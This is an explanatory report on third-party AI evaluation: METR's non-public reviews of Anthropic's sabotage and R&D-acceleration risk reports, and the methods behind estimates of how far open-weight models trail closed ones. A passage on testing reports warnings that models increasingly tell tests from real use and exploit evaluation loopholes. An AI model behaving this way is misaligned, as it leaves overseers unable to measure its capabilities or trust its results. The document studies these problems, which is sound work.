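A few organisations see much more than customers do. The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received the redacted and unredacted drafts. For a review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic's staff also answered more than two dozen questions.

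METR went further in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where it examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, together doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

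*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that, even with this access, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore saw results for models it could not fully test itself.

#### Redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

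That arrangement lets readers know how much they are taking on trust, which in this case was a lot. Using Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public can examine METR's reasoning and see how the estimate changes with the method. But outsiders can't redo the part that used unreleased models, or judge whether they would have interpreted the redacted evidence the same way. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

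Other assessments have depended less on hidden evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

#### How independent the testers are

METR relies on companies for access, so it might hesitate to criticise them, but its record is reassuring. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible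 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's public disagreement with a company shows that METR is willing to reach its own conclusions, but it can't show that the company gave METR everything relevant. After its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust to a developer that tried to game the process.

The British government's AI Security Institute can get versions of a model that no customer can use, as it did for the July 2026 cyber assessment, when the safeguards were turned off. Other researchers can't repeat that assessment with a customer account, but they could repeat the institute's tests of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro if they had the same tasks and enough computing time.

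Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities because models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A government tester with privileged access and the safeguards off faces this problem as much as a customer does, and may need to compare the test results with records of the model's behavior in ordinary use. For a closed model, the developer normally holds those records.

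## Calculating how far open-weight models trail closed ones

By Raschka's calculation, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed models on December 3, 2026. When its weights came out a month earlier, it was 64 days behind. Both figures are correct, because they answer different questions. The basic formula is:

*lag at release = date the open-weight model's weights became public − first date a publicly available closed model had the same score or a higher one*

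The subtraction is easy. Most of the work lies in finding the right dates and deciding when two uncertain scores count as the same.

### Lag at release, lag today and gap in score

The lag at release does not change after a model comes out, unless someone corrects a date or a score. The lag today uses the current date instead of the release date, and applies to the best open-weight model on that date. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given day.

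Kimi K2.6 shows how the three can change separately. Moonshot AI published its weights on April 20, 2026. The model scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. In data Epoch AI published in May, the first closed model with at least that score was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on November 18, 2025. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind at release, and 6.1 points below the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap in score to 7.8 points, while the lag had grown only to 156 days.

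| Event | Lag at release | Lag today | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day passes with no new models | No change | Grows by one day | No change |
| A better closed model comes out | No change | No sudden change | Grows |
| A better open-weight model comes out | New figure for the new model | Usually falls | Shrinks |

The lag today is the right figure for a claim about what people can download now. The lag at release is better for comparing models from different years, because it doesn't depend on when someone does the calculation.

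### When the weights became public

The first date in the formula is the day the official files became available for download. Developers often announce a model earlier, and news reports may call it open from the start.

Counterpoint Research correctly distinguished Kimi K3's announcement from its release. Moonshot AI announced the model on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights for July 27, so on July 22 Counterpoint called it "an announced open-weight model rather than a released one". Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, describes the model as "open". Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, confirmed that the company released the weights on July 27, as promised.

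Z.ai, another Chinese developer, launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for about two weeks. On launch day SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) already called the model open-source. The weights are now on Z.ai's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*.

| Model (2026) | Announced | Weights public | Lag from the announcement | Lag from the weights |
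|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | 84 days | 95 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | About two weeks later | About two weeks too short | No published figure |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | 52 days | 64 days |

Using the announcement date instead of the date the weights were released makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. The error equals the delay between the two dates, so it matters more when the lag is short. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 12-day delay is almost a fifth of the true lag. If a developer announces a model but never publishes the weights, there is no lag to calculate.

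Databases can mix the two kinds of date. A SemiAnalysis model tracker gives release dates of June 16 for GLM-5.2 and August 14 for GLM-5.3. June 16 is the day Z.ai created the model's Hugging Face repository and announced open weights, but August 14 is only the date of GLM-5.3's announcement. Sources can also get a date wrong, as SiliconANGLE's article does by putting the release of GLM-5.2 in mid-July, about a month late.

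The upload dates in the official repository's file history are normally the best evidence of when a model's weights were released. The repository's creation date can be too early, because a company may create the repository before it adds the files or makes them public. News articles can also be dated after the release, as when TechNode reported the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 5, a day after it happened.

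Developers sometimes release a model and its weights together, as Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) did with GLM-5.3-Flash in late August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). People had already tested the model anonymously under the name Ox Alpha, but that earlier hosted access doesn't change the date used in the formula.

### When the public got the closed model

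The closed model's date is the first day any customer could use it. Announcements, restricted previews and unreleased models don't count, so the lag measures only how far open-weight models trail closed models the public can use.

Epoch AI's data has two date columns that are easy to confuse. For OpenAI's o3, the "publication date" is December 20, 2024, when the company announced the model, and the "version release date" is April 16, 2025, when customers got access to it. If o3 was the first closed model to reach some score, mistakenly using the publication date would add 117 days to the calculated lag of an open-weight model that later matched it.

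Calculating the lag requires a rule for models that are withdrawn and later return. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, was withdrawn three days later and returned on July 1. Raschka's figures count from June 9, which gives Amazon's Ergo, a model that reached Fable 5's level, a lag of 175 days at release. Counting from July 1 would give 153. June 9 fits the formula better because the public had the capability then, but a careful record would mention the interruption.

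### Scores from one version of one index

The open-weight and closed models' scores have to come from the same version of the same index. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the firm gave the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 in October, and the firm's November comparison lists that model at 46. Putting these numbers in one chart would make Moonshot AI's models appear to be getting worse. Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale, because the tests in its Intelligence Index change between versions.

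Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory is a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to AI, and the ECI uses this approach. A typical formula is:

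*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 0.1, a model eight points more capable should score about 69%.

The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Benchmarks that have become too easy no longer separate the best models, but the method can still use them to help place older ones.

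Before fitting the ECI, Epoch AI converts the scores on every benchmark to a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusts for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, random guessing scores 25%. A raw score of 70% is 45 points above that, out of a possible 75, so it becomes 0.6.

New results change the estimates for old models too. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 5.8 points above o3's best in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, but only 2.7 points above it in the May 2026 data. Anyone calculating a lag should take all the scores from a single download and save a copy, because scores from a later download may produce a different result.

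### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo

By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by 64 days. It scored 337 on the Progress Index. The first publicly available closed model at that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Raschka lists as released on September 1, 2026. Kimi's weights became public on November 4.

By December 3, 29 days later, no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 and put the best closed model 31 points ahead, but this did not affect the lag.

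Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on June 9, so Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on December 1, and 177 days behind on December 3. By this measure, it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days, which Raschka rounds to three months. Ergo's release didn't change the lag of open-weight models as a whole, since a better one was already available.

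Raschka also gives the lag at release for three earlier models but doesn't name the closed models they matched. Subtracting each lag from the model's release date and comparing the resulting dates with Epoch AI's data identifies those closed models.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | A closed model reached the score | Closed models released that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | 71 days | May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o |
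| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 days | September 12, 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | 95 days | April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | 64 days | September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | 175 days | June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |

Every date matches the release of a major closed model, which is good evidence that Raschka used weight-release dates consistently. The table doesn't show a clear trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag and Ergo the longest, although they came out less than a month apart. The table covers selected flagship releases, so averaging its five lags would not give the typical lag of open-weight models.

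### Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate

Raschka's method treats each score as exact. If a closed model has 337 points and an open-weight model has 336, the open-weight model has not caught up, even though a one-point difference may be noise. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a method for Epoch AI that allows for this uncertainty. It has five steps:

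1. Estimate an ECI score for every model with enough benchmark results.
2. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
3. Resample the benchmark results many times and estimate all the scores again each time.
4. Use these samples to find the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
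5. Count the days since that date, and average the counts over the whole period.

The resampling in the third step is called bootstrapping. The computer draws results at random from the full set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so a sample may include some results twice and leave others out. A model's score will vary a lot from sample to sample if it depends heavily on a few results.

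The fourth step compares an open-weight model with a closed one within each sample. Epoch AI's threshold for counting the open-weight model as having caught up is a higher score in 5% of samples. With 1,000 samples, 60 wins (6%) would be enough, but 40 (4%) would not. The models are compared within the same sample because a change in the mix of benchmarks can move both scores up or down together. Checking whether their separate error ranges overlap would miss this.

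The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher point estimate (the best estimate of its score), the lag rose to six months. This stricter rule is close to Raschka's, because the last day on which every closed model scored lower is the day before one reached the same score.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models, because a model can lose to a closed rival in 94% of the samples and still count as level with it. The rule also tends to give shorter lags when the data are poor, because a model with few benchmark results has an uncertain score and wins more samples by chance. The four-month figure is best read as how long, on an average day in the period, closed models had been clearly better than the best open-weight model.

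But the stricter rule can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in time. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 7, 2026, scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, which would put GLM-5.1 243 days behind. With 0.07 more points it would have passed GPT-5, and the first closed model ahead of it would have been Gemini 3 Pro. The lag would then have been 140 days. (Epoch AI's data has no access label for GLM-5.1, so anyone using it in a real calculation would first have to confirm when its weights came out.)

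Whether Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models at release depends on whether small score differences count as a gap. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, because GPT-4o had already reached its score. Epoch AI's October 2025 scores also put GPT-4o slightly ahead, by 128.4 to 128.1. But Epoch AI rated Llama level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, because the two-point difference between them was within the margin of error.

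Reporting both of Epoch AI's figures, four months and six months, is better than choosing one. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

#### Why a daily average is longer than the lag at release

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in the period, including the days between open-weight releases. Raschka's figures put Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out on July 27, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on November 4. If no better open-weight model appeared in between, the lag would have grown to 194 days by November 3. The average from July 27 through November 3 would then be about 145 days, much longer than either model's lag at release.

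The 93-day lag on December 3 is therefore not enough on its own to conclude that the gap has narrowed since Epoch AI's spring estimate. Raschka calculated it only 29 days after a strong open-weight release, when the lag was still near its low point. A fair comparison would average Raschka's measure over several months too.

### Checking the estimate against the gap in score

A separate calculation can show whether the estimate is plausible. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best closed and open-weight models, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Its September 2026 analysis of the trend found that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing one by the other gives the time that closed models take to gain 8 points:

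*8 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.57 years ≈ 7 months*

The ends of the interval, 7 and 11 points, give a lag of 6 to 9 months. This range supports the six-month estimate more than the four-month one, as expected, because the 8-point gap also uses point estimates and doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores.

The division still gives a slightly longer lag than six months, partly because it assumes smooth progress, while real scores jump when companies release new models. Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 lies between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A straight line between the two closed models' scores reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, about 208 days before Kimi K2.6 came out. But nobody could use a closed model with a score that high until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, so the actual lag was 153 days.

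The result also depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days, or about eight and a half months, apart. That implies slower progress than 14 points a year, so the check is only approximate. Anyone repeating it should use a trend from the same period as the gap.

Points are also hard to interpret without a conversion. According to Epoch AI, ECI values mean nothing by themselves, though equal differences should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If that still held, a model with an 8-point lead could handle tasks about three times as long.

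### Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones were about a year in 2024, three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Much of the difference comes from changes in method.

| Estimate | What Epoch AI compared | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Individual benchmarks and training compute | Models up to 2024 | About a year |
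| October 2025 | ECI scores, averaged over score levels | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months, reported as three |
| May 2026 | ECI scores, averaged over days | January to May 2026 | Four months, or six with the stricter rule |

The 2024 estimate came before the ECI existed. The October 2025 estimate covers January 2023 onwards, so it includes much of the period for which Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of about a year. The difference between the two estimates therefore doesn't show that the lag shrank by nine months between their publication dates.

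For the October estimate, Epoch AI plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time. It measured how much later the open-weight line reached each score level, then averaged these delays. As in the later method, an open-weight model counted as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

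That method counts each score level once, when an open-weight model reaches it, and leaves out the waiting time afterwards, which the May method includes. So the new way of averaging could explain some of the increase from three months to four. The October estimate's 90% interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months, also includes four. The two figures are therefore weak evidence that the gap grew.

Even the score gaps, 7 points in October and 8 in May, are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI re-estimated the scale in between. Epoch AI described the 7-point gap as similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, but that difference shrank to 2.7 points in the May data.

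Missing scores can make a recent lag look too long. In October 2025 Epoch AI cautioned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because it didn't yet have enough results to score new open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. It expected these models to beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. In the May 2026 data, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, slightly below that model's 142.2. But a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 whose weights had been public since July 2025 scored 145.8, so the best open-weight model in October was stronger than the scores available then showed. A lag published soon after a major release is worth recalculating once more test results are in.

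## Why estimates of the lag disagree

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. Published comparisons put it about two, five, seven or eight months behind closed models. The testers agreed on the release dates, so the disagreement comes from the tests they chose, how they ran them, and how they decided that two models were equally capable.

### Four estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro

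The shortest estimate of the lag is based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an analysis by a GitHub user, pairs each record-setting open-weight model with the first closed model that scored at least as high on the index. It pairs V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older. None of the other 22 models in the analysis had a smaller gap.

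The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro's cyber skills in two ways, and the results implied different lags. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a code, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

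The lag is at least seven months, because V4 Pro didn't reach Sonnet 4.5's level. AISI adds that Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for cyber, so a stronger model may have passed V4 Pro's level earlier.

The longest estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) combined 16 benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

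| Estimate | Tests | Attempts | Matching rule | Closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1 | Not stated | First closed model with the same score or higher | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | 70 cyber tasks | 5 per task | Similar average success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | One 32-step attack | 10 runs | Average number of steps completed | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
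| CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five fields | Not stated | Similar estimated capability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI uses a simple form of item response theory, the statistical approach behind the ECI, but applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. On its scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

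Random error is too small to explain the disagreement. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points. GPT-5 scored about the same as V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, so the best closed models were gaining about 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would change the estimated lag by about two weeks.

The choice of tests matters much more. According to CAISI, the scores in DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the difference came from benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported.

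### Public and private tests

A developer can train a model on the questions in a public test, on purpose or by accident, because they are online. It can also train on similar tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building practice environments that closely mimic the tasks. Both practices make a model score higher on the test than it would on new problems of the same kind.

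CAISI's results for V4 Pro fit this explanation, but only partly.

| Test | Access | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber challenges) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
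| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the two tests that were not public, but beat it on all three mathematics tests. Public tests can also show a large gap. V4 Pro was 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. All three models scored at least 90% on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, which left little room for a gap.

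#### The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks

The best evidence on this question comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark. It compares many open-weight and closed models on nine public and eight private tests. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

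The team set score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether missing models could have changed each result, and overruled it in some cases. About 110 measurements remained.

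This method can give a longer lag than the basic formula because a model may cross several thresholds at once. If V4 Pro had an official ARC-AGI-2 score similar to the one CAISI measured, it would have crossed some thresholds first reached about five months earlier, by models such as Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and others first reached eight or nine months earlier. The basic formula would use only the most recent match. Public and private tests went through the same process, so the method doesn't explain why their results differ.

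#### How much leaked or targeted questions could explain

The lag on private tests was about four months longer. The researchers suspect that developers of open-weight models train to the test or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Those practices could explain all four months, but several other differences between the tests probably account for part of it:

- **Self-reported scores.** The researchers rated only three of the nine public tests as independently and comparably run. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight model that was first across a threshold had a self-reported score. A developer's favourable settings can make its model appear to catch up early.
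- **Closed developers' access to private tests.** OpenAI has had access to most FrontierMath problems, and closed models receive the ARC tests through their own developers' APIs. If that helped closed models, the lag on these tests is too long. Four of the eight private tests have this problem.
- **Faulty hosting.** This can make open-weight models look weaker, especially on private tests.
- **Subject matter.** All three tests in the "reasoning" category, which had the longest lag, were private.

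WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons are private tests, each run by a single organisation for all models, and they don't have the known access problems of FrontierMath and ARC. An estimate of the lag from these three alone would be better evidence than the average of all eight, though faulty hosting could still affect their results.

The researchers speculate that the lag on real work is even longer than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers and feedback. Two reports lend this some support, though neither gives a lag in months. Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic's products are better, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open-weight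 models struggled even on well-defined ones.

### Subject matter

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a separate estimate for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's general estimate in May was a lag of four months, or six under the stricter rule.

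The cyber estimate uses a version of the ECI for cyber tests. When Epoch AI assessed Claude Mythos Preview with this index, it used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured how well a model builds exploits, programs that use a vulnerability to attack a system. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

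Epoch AI's estimate differs from those for V4 Pro partly because those are lags at release. Epoch AI measured the lag in October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public since late August. If GPT-5.5 was the first publicly available closed model at that level, GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind at release.

It is hard to tell whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by less in cyber (about four months) than overall (about six). Epoch AI also tested visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly, and its *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

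### Task length

AISI's two results for V4 Pro are the clearest sign that longer tasks produce a longer lag, because AISI tested the same model both times. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. It matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on the narrow tasks, but on the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. They are three points apart on a one-step task, but on a 32-step task the first would finish 52% of the time and the second 19%. Real models can often recover from a mistake, so the effect is usually weaker.

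AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has fewer simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Either could explain why GLM-5.2 stalled after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11.

Mozilla estimated the lag on long tasks from METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its September 2026 report gives a lag of about 4.4 months. It also found that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. In 4.4 months, closed models would therefore lengthen their time horizon by a factor of 1.74:

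*2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74*

Mozilla reports this ratio too, but since it follows from the lag and the doubling time, it isn't separate evidence.

Mozilla's figure doesn't show the longer lag that AISI's network results would suggest. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and METR had tested few open-weight models. A reader of the LessWrong analysis noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested was a November 2025 version of Kimi K2. Its time horizon of 58 minutes was about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which implies a lag of about nine months.

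If both doubling times continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but the trend is based on so few models that this forecast is doubtful. Even the 4.4 months is best treated as a rough figure.

### Elicitation

Estimates of the lag can depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it didn't look for prompts, tools or other adjustments that suited them. The true lag could therefore be somewhat shorter than AISI's estimates.

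The wording of a prompt can affect the estimated lag. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the model scored 5–10% lower without that prompt. A tester who gave every model the same standard prompt might have found a longer lag.

The computing budget can have a larger effect. Lyptus Research tested AI models on 291 cyber tasks in 2026. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Time horizons in the same study had recently been doubling every 5.7 months, a rate at which newer models would take about ten months to achieve the same gain. A comparison that gave one model the larger budget and the other the smaller could therefore misstate the lag by about ten months.

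AISI and CAISI avoided this mistake by giving all the models the same limits. AISI also repeated the narrow tests with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

CAISI's limit for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond was one million "weighted" tokens, which is less strict than it sounds because input tokens count for much less than output tokens. Output tokens count in full, each new input token counts 23%, and all input, including repeated text, counts another 2%. A run with 300,000 output tokens and 20 million input tokens, one million of them new, would use 930,000 weighted tokens.

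Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out price. At the prices AISI used, a person could attack the simulated network about 70 times with V4 Pro for the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.5. If the person needed only one success, V4 Pro might be closer to Opus 4.5 than the average of ten runs suggests, although the extra attempts wouldn't help with a step that V4 Pro can never complete.

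### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's estimate was the longest of the four and relied partly on tests that outsiders can't inspect. Only two of the nine tests in CAISI's results table, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, were non-public, but they had a large influence because CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight and ARC-AGI-2 was the table's only test of abstract reasoning. If only those nine tests counted, the two would have 30% of the weight.

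By a rough calculation using CAISI's test weights, Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro by an average of 7.7 percentage points on the nine tests. Without the two non-public tests, the lead falls to 4.0 points. These averages don't convert directly into months, because CAISI's estimate accounts for the difficulty of each task. But a lag based only on the public tests would probably be much shorter than eight months.

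CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't choose tests on which V4 Pro did badly. Non-public tests are also the best protection against training on the questions. CAISI ran the model on its own rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check for mistakes in the setup. The long lag on AISI's simulated network makes CAISI's eight-month estimate more plausible, although that test covers only cyber. Outsiders still can't check PortBench, which is a weakness, but CAISI has promised to describe it in more detail.

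The cost comparison is also open to objection, because CAISI compared V4 Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI had found that V4 Pro cost about 45 times less than Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved, so CAISI's result alone might understate how much cheaper V4 Pro can be than closed models.

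CAISI's published rule for choosing a comparison model excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That answers the suspicion that CAISI picked a favourable model. But because the rule excludes expensive models, the comparison can't show how much a customer would save by switching from one. CAISI's comparison is useful for choosing between V4 Pro and the cheapest similar American model, and AISI's is useful to someone already paying for Opus 4.5, but neither affects the estimated lag.

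### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and later models

Estimates for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, disagree less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches it to one model on overall capability and to another on cyber capability.

| Estimate for GLM-5.2 | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
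| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The Artificial Analysis index again gave the shortest lag. The two government institutes agreed on the match for cyber, but they work together and may share some assumptions.

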